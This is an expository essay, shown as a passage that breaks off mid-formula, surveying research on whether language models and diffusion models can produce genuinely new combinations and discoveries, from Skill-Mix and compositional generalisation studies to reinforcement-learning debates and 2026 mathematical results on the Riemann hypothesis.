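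Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, built a test on this argument. They listed 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. For each question they drew $k$ skills and one topic at random, and a model had to use all the skills in a sensible text of at most $k-1$ sentences. With fewer sentences than skills, at least one sentence had to combine two or more skills. In a text about duelling, GPT-4 wrote that victory in "this dance with steel" was as certain as an object's fall to the ground, which combines a metaphor with everyday physics.

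GPT-4 was the strongest model they tested. With only the best of three attempts counted, it got full marks on 94% of pairs of skills, 52% of sets of four and 29% of sets of six. Most of the other models already failed at sets of three. The researchers then removed the most common skills and stopped giving credit when a text named the skill it was supposed to illustrate. GPT-4's score fell to 12% for sets of five and 8% for sets of six.

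To estimate how many of these successes were new, they calculated an upper limit on the share of combinations with an example in the training text:

$$p_s^{\,k}\,p_t\,L$$

Here $p_s$ is how often an average skill appears in a piece of text, $p_t$ is the same for a topic, and $L$ is the number of sentences in the collection. With values from RedPajama, a large public collection of text, the limit is 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of sets of five, so more than a third of those successes must have been new combinations. Nearly all of its successes with six skills must also have been new combinations.

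The formula assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Rhetorical devices probably cluster, so that a speech containing one is more likely to contain others. The estimate also uses RedPajama in place of GPT-4's real training data, which OpenAI has not released. The 80-fold margin for six skills leaves room for some clustering, but nobody has measured how much skills cluster.

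Skill-Mix is good evidence against the cruder version of the stochastic parrot claim, that models only repeat their training text. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because a text can contain an unrelated metaphor and red herring, whereas two medical facts have to fit together before they suggest a cure.

### New sentences from old parts

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, could check directly which generated text was new because they had the training text of all four models they studied. The largest was GPT-2, from 2019. They gave each model the openings of 1,000 documents, let it continue each one for about 1,000 words, and searched the training text for what it had written. They ran the same search on the human-written continuations of those documents.

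The models produced new short sequences of words less often than people did, but new sequences of more than six words more often. In the three models trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of pairs of neighbouring words were new, compared with 6% in the human text. About two thirds of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure that occurred nowhere in its training text, a similar share to people's. These figures come from a common setting in which the model chooses each word from its 40 most likely candidates. When the researchers removed that limit, even the word pairs were more novel than people's, but the text got worse.

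Fewer than 5% of the ten-word sequences the models generated came from the training text, but GPT-2 occasionally copied a passage of over 1,000 words. Copied passages of 100 words or more had appeared in training more than ten times on average.

GPT-2 also coined words, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". It formed 96% of its new words correctly, compared with 99% for people, and chose the right ending for 72 of 74 new plurals. But the researchers judged about 12% of its new words clearly or probably unsuitable in context, compared with 0.3% of people's. In one text, GPT-2 offered a "no-knockout" version of something so that "you can actually be knocked out". GPT-2 had learned to recombine parts of words and sentences grammatically, but it could not yet reliably make the results meaningful. Its error rates don't show how often current models make these mistakes.

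### Pictures made of patches

Image generators can also combine familiar pieces into a new image that makes no sense as a whole. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how this happens in one type of network, precisely enough to predict individual images.

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to pictures and have the network learn to remove it. The trained network then starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture appears. Oddly, a network that did this perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At time $t$, the ideal network would move the noisy picture $x$ in the direction

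$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_i\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_i-x\right)W_t(y_i\mid x)$$

Each $y_i$ is a training picture, and $\bar\alpha_t$ depends on how much noise remains. The bracketed term pulls the noisy picture towards a faded copy of $y_i$. The weight $W_t$ is the probability that the noisy picture started out as $y_i$. As the noisy picture gets closer to one training picture, that training picture's weight grows and its pull gets stronger, until the result is a copy of it.

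Convolutional networks, a common design for images, can't do this because they work out the change to each pixel from a small area around it, using the same calculation everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best that a network can do under these limits. Each small patch moves towards the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any position in any training picture. Distant patches can follow different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic.

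The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. The network can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. It can produce stripes two pixels wide, but not a single white dot on black, because eight of the nine pixels in the dot's patch are black. The number of pictures it can produce from these two examples grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

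The researchers measured how the patches shrink as trained networks generate a picture, and put those sizes into the theory. They then gave the theory and the networks the same starting noise. On four collections of small pictures, the theory's typical score with the best-matched network was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theory also predicted the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. These happen because patches in the late stages are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

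The theory leaves out attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other and which transformers depend on. For a network with attention, the theory's typical score fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the assumption that the network copies training pictures. Where the theory predicted a jumble of patches, that network often produced a recognisable object, and the theory does not explain how. It also doesn't cover the more complex generators that work on compressed pictures. But it shows that a network can produce an enormous variety of original pictures without any representation of the objects in them.

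### A network trained to combine

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people combine ideas systematically. For example, someone who understands "skip" and "jump backwards" also understands "skip backwards". They thought neural networks only learn associations, so nothing guarantees that a network will combine ideas this way.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a transformer practice at combining words. In each round of training, it received a few examples from a new invented language and had to interpret new instructions in that language. In one round, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so the answer to "dax fep" would be three red circles. The words and rules changed from round to round, so memorising them didn't help.

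Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples from such a language and ten new instructions. People answered 80.7% correctly, and the network 82.4%. The network also made some of the same mistakes, such as translating each word into exactly one circle, partly because the researchers had included typical human mistakes in its training answers at about the rate people make them. The network's best answers are a better measure of its ability, and in the most successful of ten training runs they were all correct.

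In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network again and looked more closely at the standard test, on which the network scored 95.2%. The test has 200 invented languages. In 178 of them, the combination of rule types had already occurred in training, and only one language had a new type of rule, so the network mostly had to fit new words into familiar patterns.

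Accuracy fell when the researchers varied the patterns. It was 98.4% for two-word instructions and 64.5% for eight-word instructions, although training had included both lengths. For nine-word instructions, one word longer than any in training, it was 16.3%. The network failed completely on a rule that just returns one item, which is simpler than any rule it had practised. It could also apply two rules correctly on their own but fail when it had to apply one to the result of the other. It succeeded with new pairings of familiar parts of rules.

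This is strong evidence about one small network trained only on short instructions, but it doesn't settle what larger models can do. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability to make new combinations from a few examples also emerges in large language models trained on ordinary text. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) objects that even a network's success would not rebut the original argument, because Lake and Baroni do not explain why their training would guarantee systematic behaviour. That objection matters for a theory of the human mind, but a system can make discoveries without such a guarantee if it succeeds often enough. Even the people in the experiment got about a fifth of the answers wrong.

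### Two operations, one after the other

Applying one rule to the result of another is also hard for a larger model that has only just learned the rules. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ten sentence transformations, each with a label such as A or B. One turns "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist", and another turns a statement into a question. The model also practised some pairs of transformations, such as A with B and B with C. The researchers then tested it on pairs it had not practised, such as A with C.

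The model got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right but none of the new pairs. It also got none of the practised pairs exactly right when it had to give the final sentence directly, so the zero on new pairs is weak evidence that it can't recombine what it knows. In a fairer comparison, where the intermediate sentence was available, the model got 82.7% of practised pairs right but only 4.9% of new ones. In a version where training left out the intermediate sentences, it got 8.5% of new pairs right.

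The model's internal activity for the different transformations was almost perfectly separable. It had evidently learned to tell them apart, but this was not enough for it to combine them. However, the researchers had only about 500 examples of each practised pair and tested just two new pairs. Llama could probably turn a sentence into a passive question if asked in plain English. The experiment tested the much narrower ability to combine newly learned labels after a small amount of fine-tuning.

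### Thinking of the punchline first

In Patel's medical example, one symptom connects two causes. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, turned this kind of connection into a task they could score exactly. They compare it to a riddle: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline connects shoes and spies, and whoever makes up the riddle has to think of it first, although it comes last.

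The study uses four tasks, two about finding connections and two about building patterns. *Sibling discovery* uses an invented network of "parents", each with its own "children". Every training example names two children of the same parent and then the parent. The model has to produce new examples without ever seeing the list of which children belong to which parent. In *triangle discovery*, it has to name three items that are all linked to each other.

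*Circle construction* and *line construction* need no stored facts. The model writes a list of links that can be rearranged to form a closed circle or a line. For example, the list 3–7, 5–3, 7–5 forms a circle because it can be rearranged as 3–7, 7–5, 5–3. A list doesn't count as new if it only changes the numbers and keeps the same scrambled order.

For a set $T$ of the model's outputs, the score is

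$$\frac{\text{number of different outputs in } T \text{ that are correct and not in the training data}}{|T|}$$

If a model produces 1,000 examples, of which 600 are copies, 100 break the rules and the remaining 300 include only 200 distinct examples, it scores 0.2. A model can't score well just by following the rules or just by producing random output.

Ordinary next-token training did badly because it offers a shortcut. During training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. By the time it has to predict "sneakers", it already has "shoes" and "spies", and only needs to look up what they have in common. It quickly learns to do this, so training doesn't teach it to choose the punchline first. It then has to learn pair by pair which children share a parent. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but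 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so the model needs far more data to learn the pairs than the links.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers mixed ordinary training with training in which the model had to predict several tokens at once, given meaningless tokens in place of the correct earlier ones. This raised the score of a version of Gemma with 2 billion weights nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks, mainly because the model copied less. A much smaller transformer gained little or nothing from the method. But a diffusion model for text, which fills in all the tokens together over several steps, scored up to five times as high as a transformer of similar size with ordinary training.

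The researchers also moved the randomness from its usual place, the choice of each token, to the input. They put a string of random characters, called a seed, in front of every training example, and gave the model new seeds when they tested it. Although the seeds had nothing to do with the examples, the model produced varied and original outputs when it always chose the most likely token, and longer seeds worked better. Without seeds, Gemma produced almost nothing new, even when it drew its tokens at random.

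Nagarajan and colleagues do not know why this works. They suggest that a seed lets the model settle on one idea at the start, while ordinary sampling makes it work out the next token for many possible ideas at once. For the smaller transformer, the advantage on the discovery tasks depended on a common setting that limits each draw to the 50 most likely tokens. The method also requires special training, and the researchers tested it only on their small tasks.

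The results are about how efficiently a model learns, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap between the training methods to shrink as data increases. They also did not test models that reason in writing, which can write down "sneakers" and look for two things connected with it before composing the riddle. They doubt that this is efficient when there are too many possible ideas to write out. That is a fair worry about a search through the whole of medicine, but it doesn't apply to a search that starts from one symptom.

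### Exploring, combining and transforming in mathematics

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of mathematical tests based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. A program generates the problems from 40 templates and calculates the answers, so the researchers could control exactly what a model practised. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on new ones.

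In the test of *exploring*, the model practised easy problems and then tried harder ones of the same type. Practice on logic puzzles raised its accuracy by 61 percentage points at the level it had practised and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But on the hardest problems about greatest common divisors, accuracy stayed at 3% even after the model had practised every easier level.

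To test *combining*, the researchers trained the model on two skills separately, then gave it problems that required both. For example, they trained it to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, then tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in most cases training raised its accuracy on the combined problems by 6 percentage points or less, and in this example not at all. The largest gain was 15 points, and most of it disappeared when the researchers replaced one of the two skills in that case with a related one.

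In tests of *transforming*, the method that the model had been trained on was useless or very slow. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which the model can solve by working through the cases. The test problem is to count the words of length $n$ that can be made from three letters, with $n-1$ copies of each. It is far easier to solve this by counting all $3^n$ words and subtracting the three that repeat one letter $n$ times. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. On one type of matrix problem, accuracy was 70% before training and fell by 30 points afterwards, so training on the familiar method made the model worse at finding another.

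That 70% also reveals a weakness in the test. A problem can require a method that the practice problems didn't and still be familiar from the model's earlier training. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) checked 100 of the transforming problems with models of about the same size. The base model could already solve 42 and no version could solve 34, so only about 24 could show whether training had helped.

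In later experiments, models combined skills more successfully. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that practised writing programs to simulate moving objects went from solving almost none to 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a box that both rotates and moves. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively new idea. The paper suggests that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can join two modules, whereas OMEGA's problems require a new line of reasoning.

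Practice at combining skills can also help. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems in two linked parts, where the answer to one part goes into the next, and tested them on problems in three parts. The smallest model, with 4 billion weights, solved 69% of them, compared with 40% after training on single problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model that could already do each part improved from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts only if it had first learned from some two-part examples. This conflicts with an earlier result by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

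The form of a combination also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could use more numbers than in training and build expressions with new structures, but it remained weak at expressions like $a-(b\times(c+d))$, where most of the calculation is on the right. This may be the riddle problem again, since the model has to write $a$ first even though the calculation uses it last.

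Scores on OMEGA have also risen. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained models on correct solutions before reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts per problem, a model trained on varied solutions solved 45.4% of the combining and transforming problems, and one trained on similar solutions solved 39.4%. But the reinforcement learning included other problems of these kinds, so they were less new to the models than in the original test.

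### Which kinds of recombination hold up?

Neural networks recombine what they know most reliably when they put new items into a familiar pattern. GPT-2 could do this with word endings in 2019, and Lake and Baroni's network did it with invented words. Networks are less reliable at chaining several steps, but they improve greatly when they have practised some chains and can write down the intermediate results. They do worst on problems where the practised method is the wrong one, but those results come from small models, which are poor evidence of what the largest ones can do.

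On this evidence, the connection in Patel's question should not be especially hard to make. It applies a familiar pattern, "these two things cause the same symptom," to a new pair of facts. The difficulty is finding the right pair, because even 10,000 medical facts form about 50 million pairs, and nothing prompts a model that answers one question at a time to consider most of them.

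## Does training on human text confine a model to what people have already written?

A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote, and some critics conclude that it can only repeat or average that text. The programmer Sean Goedecke rejects this argument in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* He thinks people also make new ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced, so this argument would rule out invention by people too.

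The claim about repetition also fails for a simpler reason. Because a model gives every token some probability at each step, no text has a probability of zero, not even the first proof of a theorem that nobody has proved yet. (Many developers limit each choice to the most likely tokens, which does exclude some texts.)

The fact that a language model can produce any text, including text nobody has written, shows very little by itself, because a program that picks tokens at random can too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance that such a program writes one particular text of 100 tokens is about 1 in $10^{470}$. The useful questions are how likely the model is to produce a good new idea, and whether the model or anything else can recognise it.

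### How many tries a good idea takes

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of failing $k$ times in a row is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in a hundred tries, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000. Someone who tested the model a hundred times would probably decide that it couldn't solve the problem.

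More tries help only if something can check the answers. Without a check, 10,000 tries produce, on average, one right answer and thousands of wrong ones, with no way to tell which is right.

Goedecke thinks a model with a checker attached is too much like random search. Nobody would say that a random number generator connected to a program that tests for primes was clever enough to invent new primes. That is fair for primes, because about one in 230 numbers with 100 digits is prime, so a few hundred random guesses will probably find one. Correct proofs are far too rare to find by blind guessing, so a model that finds one in 10,000 tries has itself ruled out nearly all the wrong candidates.

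### Three ways to outdo the sources

The claim about averaging is harder to dismiss, because next-token training does make a model imitate the mixture of people who wrote its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied when such a model can do better than any of those people. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and fine-tuned small language models on paragraphs the experts wrote about it. A model "transcends" its sources if it scores higher on a test than the best expert.

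*Denoising* works like a vote. In one version, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave wrong answers that mostly differed, so the right answer was usually the most common. A model that always chose the most likely token got over 80% of the facts right. When it drew tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert. In an earlier experiment that Abreu and colleagues cite, a model trained on chess games by players rated 1000 reached a rating of 1500, which means it could expect to win about 95% of the points against a player rated 1000.

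Denoising requires sources whose errors are independent. If most people share the same misconception, the vote goes the wrong way. *Selection* can still work in that case, provided people write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how often expert $a$ is right about question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of the text about $x$ that comes from $a$. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture is right 78% of the time. If each writes half the text in both fields, it is right only 60% of the time and gains nothing. In the experiments, models got almost every fact right even when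 each expert knew only 1% of them, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

*Generalisation* applies to questions that no single expert can answer, because they combine facts known to different experts. The training data has to contain many examples of combining facts. With 80,000 such examples, each using two facts from the same expert, a model with a billion weights answered 34% of the questions that crossed between experts, compared with the 20% that simple statistical shortcuts would get. More varied wording raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Writing down the step turns the task into selection, since the model then needs only one expert's fact at a time.

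This third way is the closest to the medical connection in Patel's question, and it shows that imitating specialists can produce answers that none of them had. But the questions in the experiment specified which two facts to combine, whereas a discoverer has to find that out. Denoising and selection also can't correct a mistake that every source makes. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", which would require something besides better use of what the sources knew.

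### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the obvious candidate for moving a model beyond what people have written, because it rewards correct answers rather than imitation. However, it can only reward a solution that the model has produced, so researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or just makes existing ones more reliable.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for the second view. It tested models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single try, but the originals overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematical problems, with 128 tries each, an original model with 32 billion weights solved a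 share of the problems about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version did.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A on 20% of tries and problem B on 1%. Afterwards, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B. Its average success rate rises from 10.5% to 45% with one try per problem, but falls from 96% to 50% with 256 tries.

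With enough tries, a model can also guess a numerical answer without solving the problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems it got right. In a harder competition, it could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the share of problems solved at every number of tries, so it did seem to extend what the model could solve.

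The main reply came from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 study. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL found that models kept learning to solve new problems on some difficult programming and out-of-distribution tasks, but levelled off on others. The survey concludes that the limit depends on the original model, the task and the length of training.

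The most direct answer to Yue and colleagues is that their measure hides gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, $p$ is probably around 1/8, and then

$$\text{pass@}256=1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256}\approx 1-1.4\times10^{-15}$$

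More training on that problem cannot noticeably improve the model's score on it with 256 tries, but it can make the model concentrate on the solutions it already produces most often and lose rarer ones that other problems need. In the paper's training runs, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised the single-try score on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score with 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

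Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 tries. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the score with 256 tries rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. This works without any correct attempts to reward because making the wrong attempts less likely leaves more probability for everything else.

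However, the gains are small. A refined version of the method, which concentrates on problems with few or no successes, raised the 256-try score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points. The study used models with about 7 billion weights and a single training set. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of showing no success in 256, so a problem counted as "unsolvable" here may just be one the model rarely solves.

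### When sharpening becomes a new ability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making existing skills more reliable can itself create new abilities. A five-step solution is right only if every step is right. If each step is independently right 30% of the time, the whole solution is right about 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). If training raises each step to 70%, that figure rises to about 17%.

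Researchers tested models on four invented systems of algebra, including one based on the rules for combining moves of a Rubik's cube. The models practised only single operations, then attempted chains of two to five. After practising, they could solve some chains they couldn't solve before. Their chance of getting a whole chain right correlated with the product of their chances of getting each step right, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. They got worse at some individual skills, because training maximises the average reward, which can rise even when performance on a few problems falls.

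Whether this is a new ability depends on how many tries the model gets. At 0.24% per try, the original model has only a 27% chance of succeeding in 128 tries, but a 91% chance in 1,000. Yue and colleagues could fairly say that the original model could already produce the solution. For longer chains of steps, that becomes a technicality. If a proof needs 20 steps and each is right half the time, a try succeeds about once in a million. Raising the accuracy of each step to 90% raises the chance to about one in eight, and a mathematician would say that only the improved system can find the proof.

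Some evidence also comes from models' internal features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 that had no measurable role in reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. The paper concludes that training built these behaviours from scratch. That may be too strong, because training might have redirected the model towards something it already represented, as with the code names for cities.

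The two sides now disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens skills the original model already has and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also finds support for the view that models learn to combine skills from earlier training, though it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. Both conclusions are compatible with a model going beyond existing human results, because a new result can consist entirely of familiar steps.

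### Were the early models incapable of discovery?

If a model can in principle go beyond its sources, the lack of discoveries up to 2025 needs another explanation. The AI researcher Cole Wyeth offered the simplest one in early 2025, that language models can't do original research. He wrote that they had produced "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", though he accepted that they could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods.

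Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, doubted this and asked for counterexamples. He had heard second-hand about a chemist who was stuck on one step in making a chemical. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that worked. The chemist assumed the idea came from the web but couldn't find it anywhere, even knowing what to look for. Demski drew only a weak conclusion from this. He also thought models piece together a picture of the world from scattered information, as in the experiment with the unnamed city, and that this picture could contain things nobody had written down.

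People replied with other examples, and nearly all were disputed. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had found a record-sized solution to a problem in combinatorics, but its language model wrote millions of programs inside a larger search system. Another Google system had proposed five hypotheses in biology, one of which matched a result that biologists had not yet published. A sceptical reader then reported that the biologists had already published a related finding and given it to the system. In a third case, models had suggested a conjecture to three mathematicians and found an elegant proof of it, which the mathematicians picked out from many wrong ones.

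One person argued that mathematicians often work the same way. They think of five half-formed generalisations, reject four, and notice something interesting while the fifth is failing. If a model supplies the candidates and a person filters them, both deserve credit for the insight. The same person warned that if they don't share the credit, progress will look like a sudden jump when models begin to filter candidates too.

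Later results have refuted Wyeth's main point. He had said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had invented the conjecture for that purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a survey of discovery rates in August, *Q* (2026), which lists three problems from well-known collections that AI had helped to solve that year. Wyeth has since said that he underestimated how far reasoning models could go. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had bet against AI at odds of 3 to 1, wrote in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) that he now expected to lose. These results show that language models can do original research, but they don't explain why the models of early 2025 had done so little.

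### A missing background search

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern attributes models' lack of major discoveries to two differences between them and human researchers. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so it can't learn from its own work. Gwern compares this to amnesia and knows of no one who made a major discovery after losing the ability to form new memories. A model also works only when someone gives it a task, whereas a person's mind keeps making connections at rest, when many sudden ideas arrive.

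Gwern proposes a loop to fill this gap:

1. Draw two concepts at random from a store of knowledge.
2. Ask a model to look for a connection that is not obvious.
3. Have a second model score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that later rounds can build on them.

Combining two items at a time may be enough, because the loop can treat a useful pair as one item and combine it with another. The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. Almost all pairs are useless, so the search is expensive. Gwern guesses that it might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use and calls this the "daydreaming tax".

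The critic is the weakest part. If it wrongly approves 1% of the 50 million possible pairs of medical facts in the earlier example, it will pass on about 500,000 bad ideas, with the few good ones hidden among them. This problem is mostly absent in mathematics because a proof checker makes almost no such mistakes.

The discoveries of 2026 support Gwern's general idea that models needed to generate more and filter better. They give little support to the part about daydreaming, because people usually chose the target. METR quotes Anthropic's description of its search for security flaws, where the instruction amounted to asking the model to find a flaw in a given program. The company's work on the Riemann hypothesis likewise began when an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. In both cases, people specified exactly what to look for but gave little guidance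 on method.

### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

Another explanation is that models know the relevant facts but fail to apply them. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, tested this with pairs of patents that have very similar wording but describe different inventions. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether the two patents in a pair were the same, it wrongly answered yes about 70% of the time.

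The researchers then had the model write six questions about each patent, such as what a certain component does. The model answered them either from memory or using passages from relevant scientific papers, then judged the pair again. Its own answers from memory produced most of the improvement, and the papers added a little more. Even the questions alone helped somewhat. If the model had lacked the knowledge, only the papers should have helped much.

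This suggests that most of the errors came from unused knowledge. But every pair of patents in the test was different, so anything that made a model say "no" more often would have raised its score. The models did have such tendencies; one called the patents different when asked if they were different, and the same when asked if they were the same. Much larger versions of Llama also did well without help from scientific papers.

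The explanation also fits later reasoning models, which write out intermediate questions and answers before they reply, roughly as Wu and colleagues had to make Llama do. It fits less well with discoveries that need a fact from an experiment nobody has done, because no amount of questioning will get that fact out of a model.

### Sharing knowledge and creating it

In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) connects a model's ability to go beyond human knowledge to how developers train it and how people use it. Models trained on human judgement mainly share what people already know and rarely go beyond the best human experts. Models trained on feedback from the world, such as the result of running a program or checking an answer, can go further. He treats the distinction as a continuum.

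Repeated attempts also help more with a knowledge-creating model than with a knowledge-sharing one. Asking a knowledge-sharing model once gets you what an expert would say, and asking again adds little. With a knowledge-creating model, using billions of tokens on one problem can be worthwhile. This is because pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises with k. An idea with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt will almost never reach someone who asks once, but it probably will reach someone who asks tens of thousands of times. An earlier note, *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2025), assumed that people consult a chatbot when they expect the answer to exist somewhere in public. If most people used chatbots this way, few were asking for discoveries, and even fewer were asking thousands of times.

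If this explanation is right, discoveries should have increased most where checking is easy. METR's figures support it only partly. Reports of security flaws, which a working attack can confirm, rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 disclosed flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of those. Mathematical problems also seem to be getting solved more often. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven optimisation problems, such as training a small language model as fast as possible or improving a chess program, even though a computer can score most of them.

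METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle". Companies may have spent much more on finding security flaws, or may be keeping their improvements in efficiency secret. Some of the tasks may also be harder for models. A program can easily check a new attempt at a record that experts have competed over for years, but each attempt may still have only a tiny chance of beating it.

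## What do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show?

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether AI can make discoveries, because people can check a proof and look up what mathematicians already knew. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that this didn't necessarily mean they could do research, because olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. By the end of 2026, AI had helped settle some of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

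How much such a result shows about models depends on what people already knew, what the new step was, who thought of it and how much searching it took. Two results on the same problem, from August and November, have unusually detailed histories.

### Primes and zeros

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number $x$, roughly one number in $\ln x$ is prime, so near a million it is about one in 14. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million predicts about 78,630 primes, about 130 more than the real count of 78,498. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis to lay readers as the claim that this error always stays about as small as it would if chance decided which numbers are prime, which means never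 much larger than $\sqrt{x}$. For a million, $\sqrt{x}$ is 1,000.

Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. These have a real and an imaginary part, so each one corresponds to a point on a plane. The function is zero at infinitely many points in a certain vertical strip, and the hypothesis says that all of these zeros have real part 1/2. In other words, they all lie on one vertical line.

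The link to primes is easiest to see if each prime $p$, and each power of $p$, counts as $\ln p$ instead of 1. Mathematicians call this total a von Mangoldt sum. Up to 100 it is about 94, and in general

$$\sum_{p^k\le x}\ln p=x-\sum_{\rho}\frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho}-\text{smaller terms}$$

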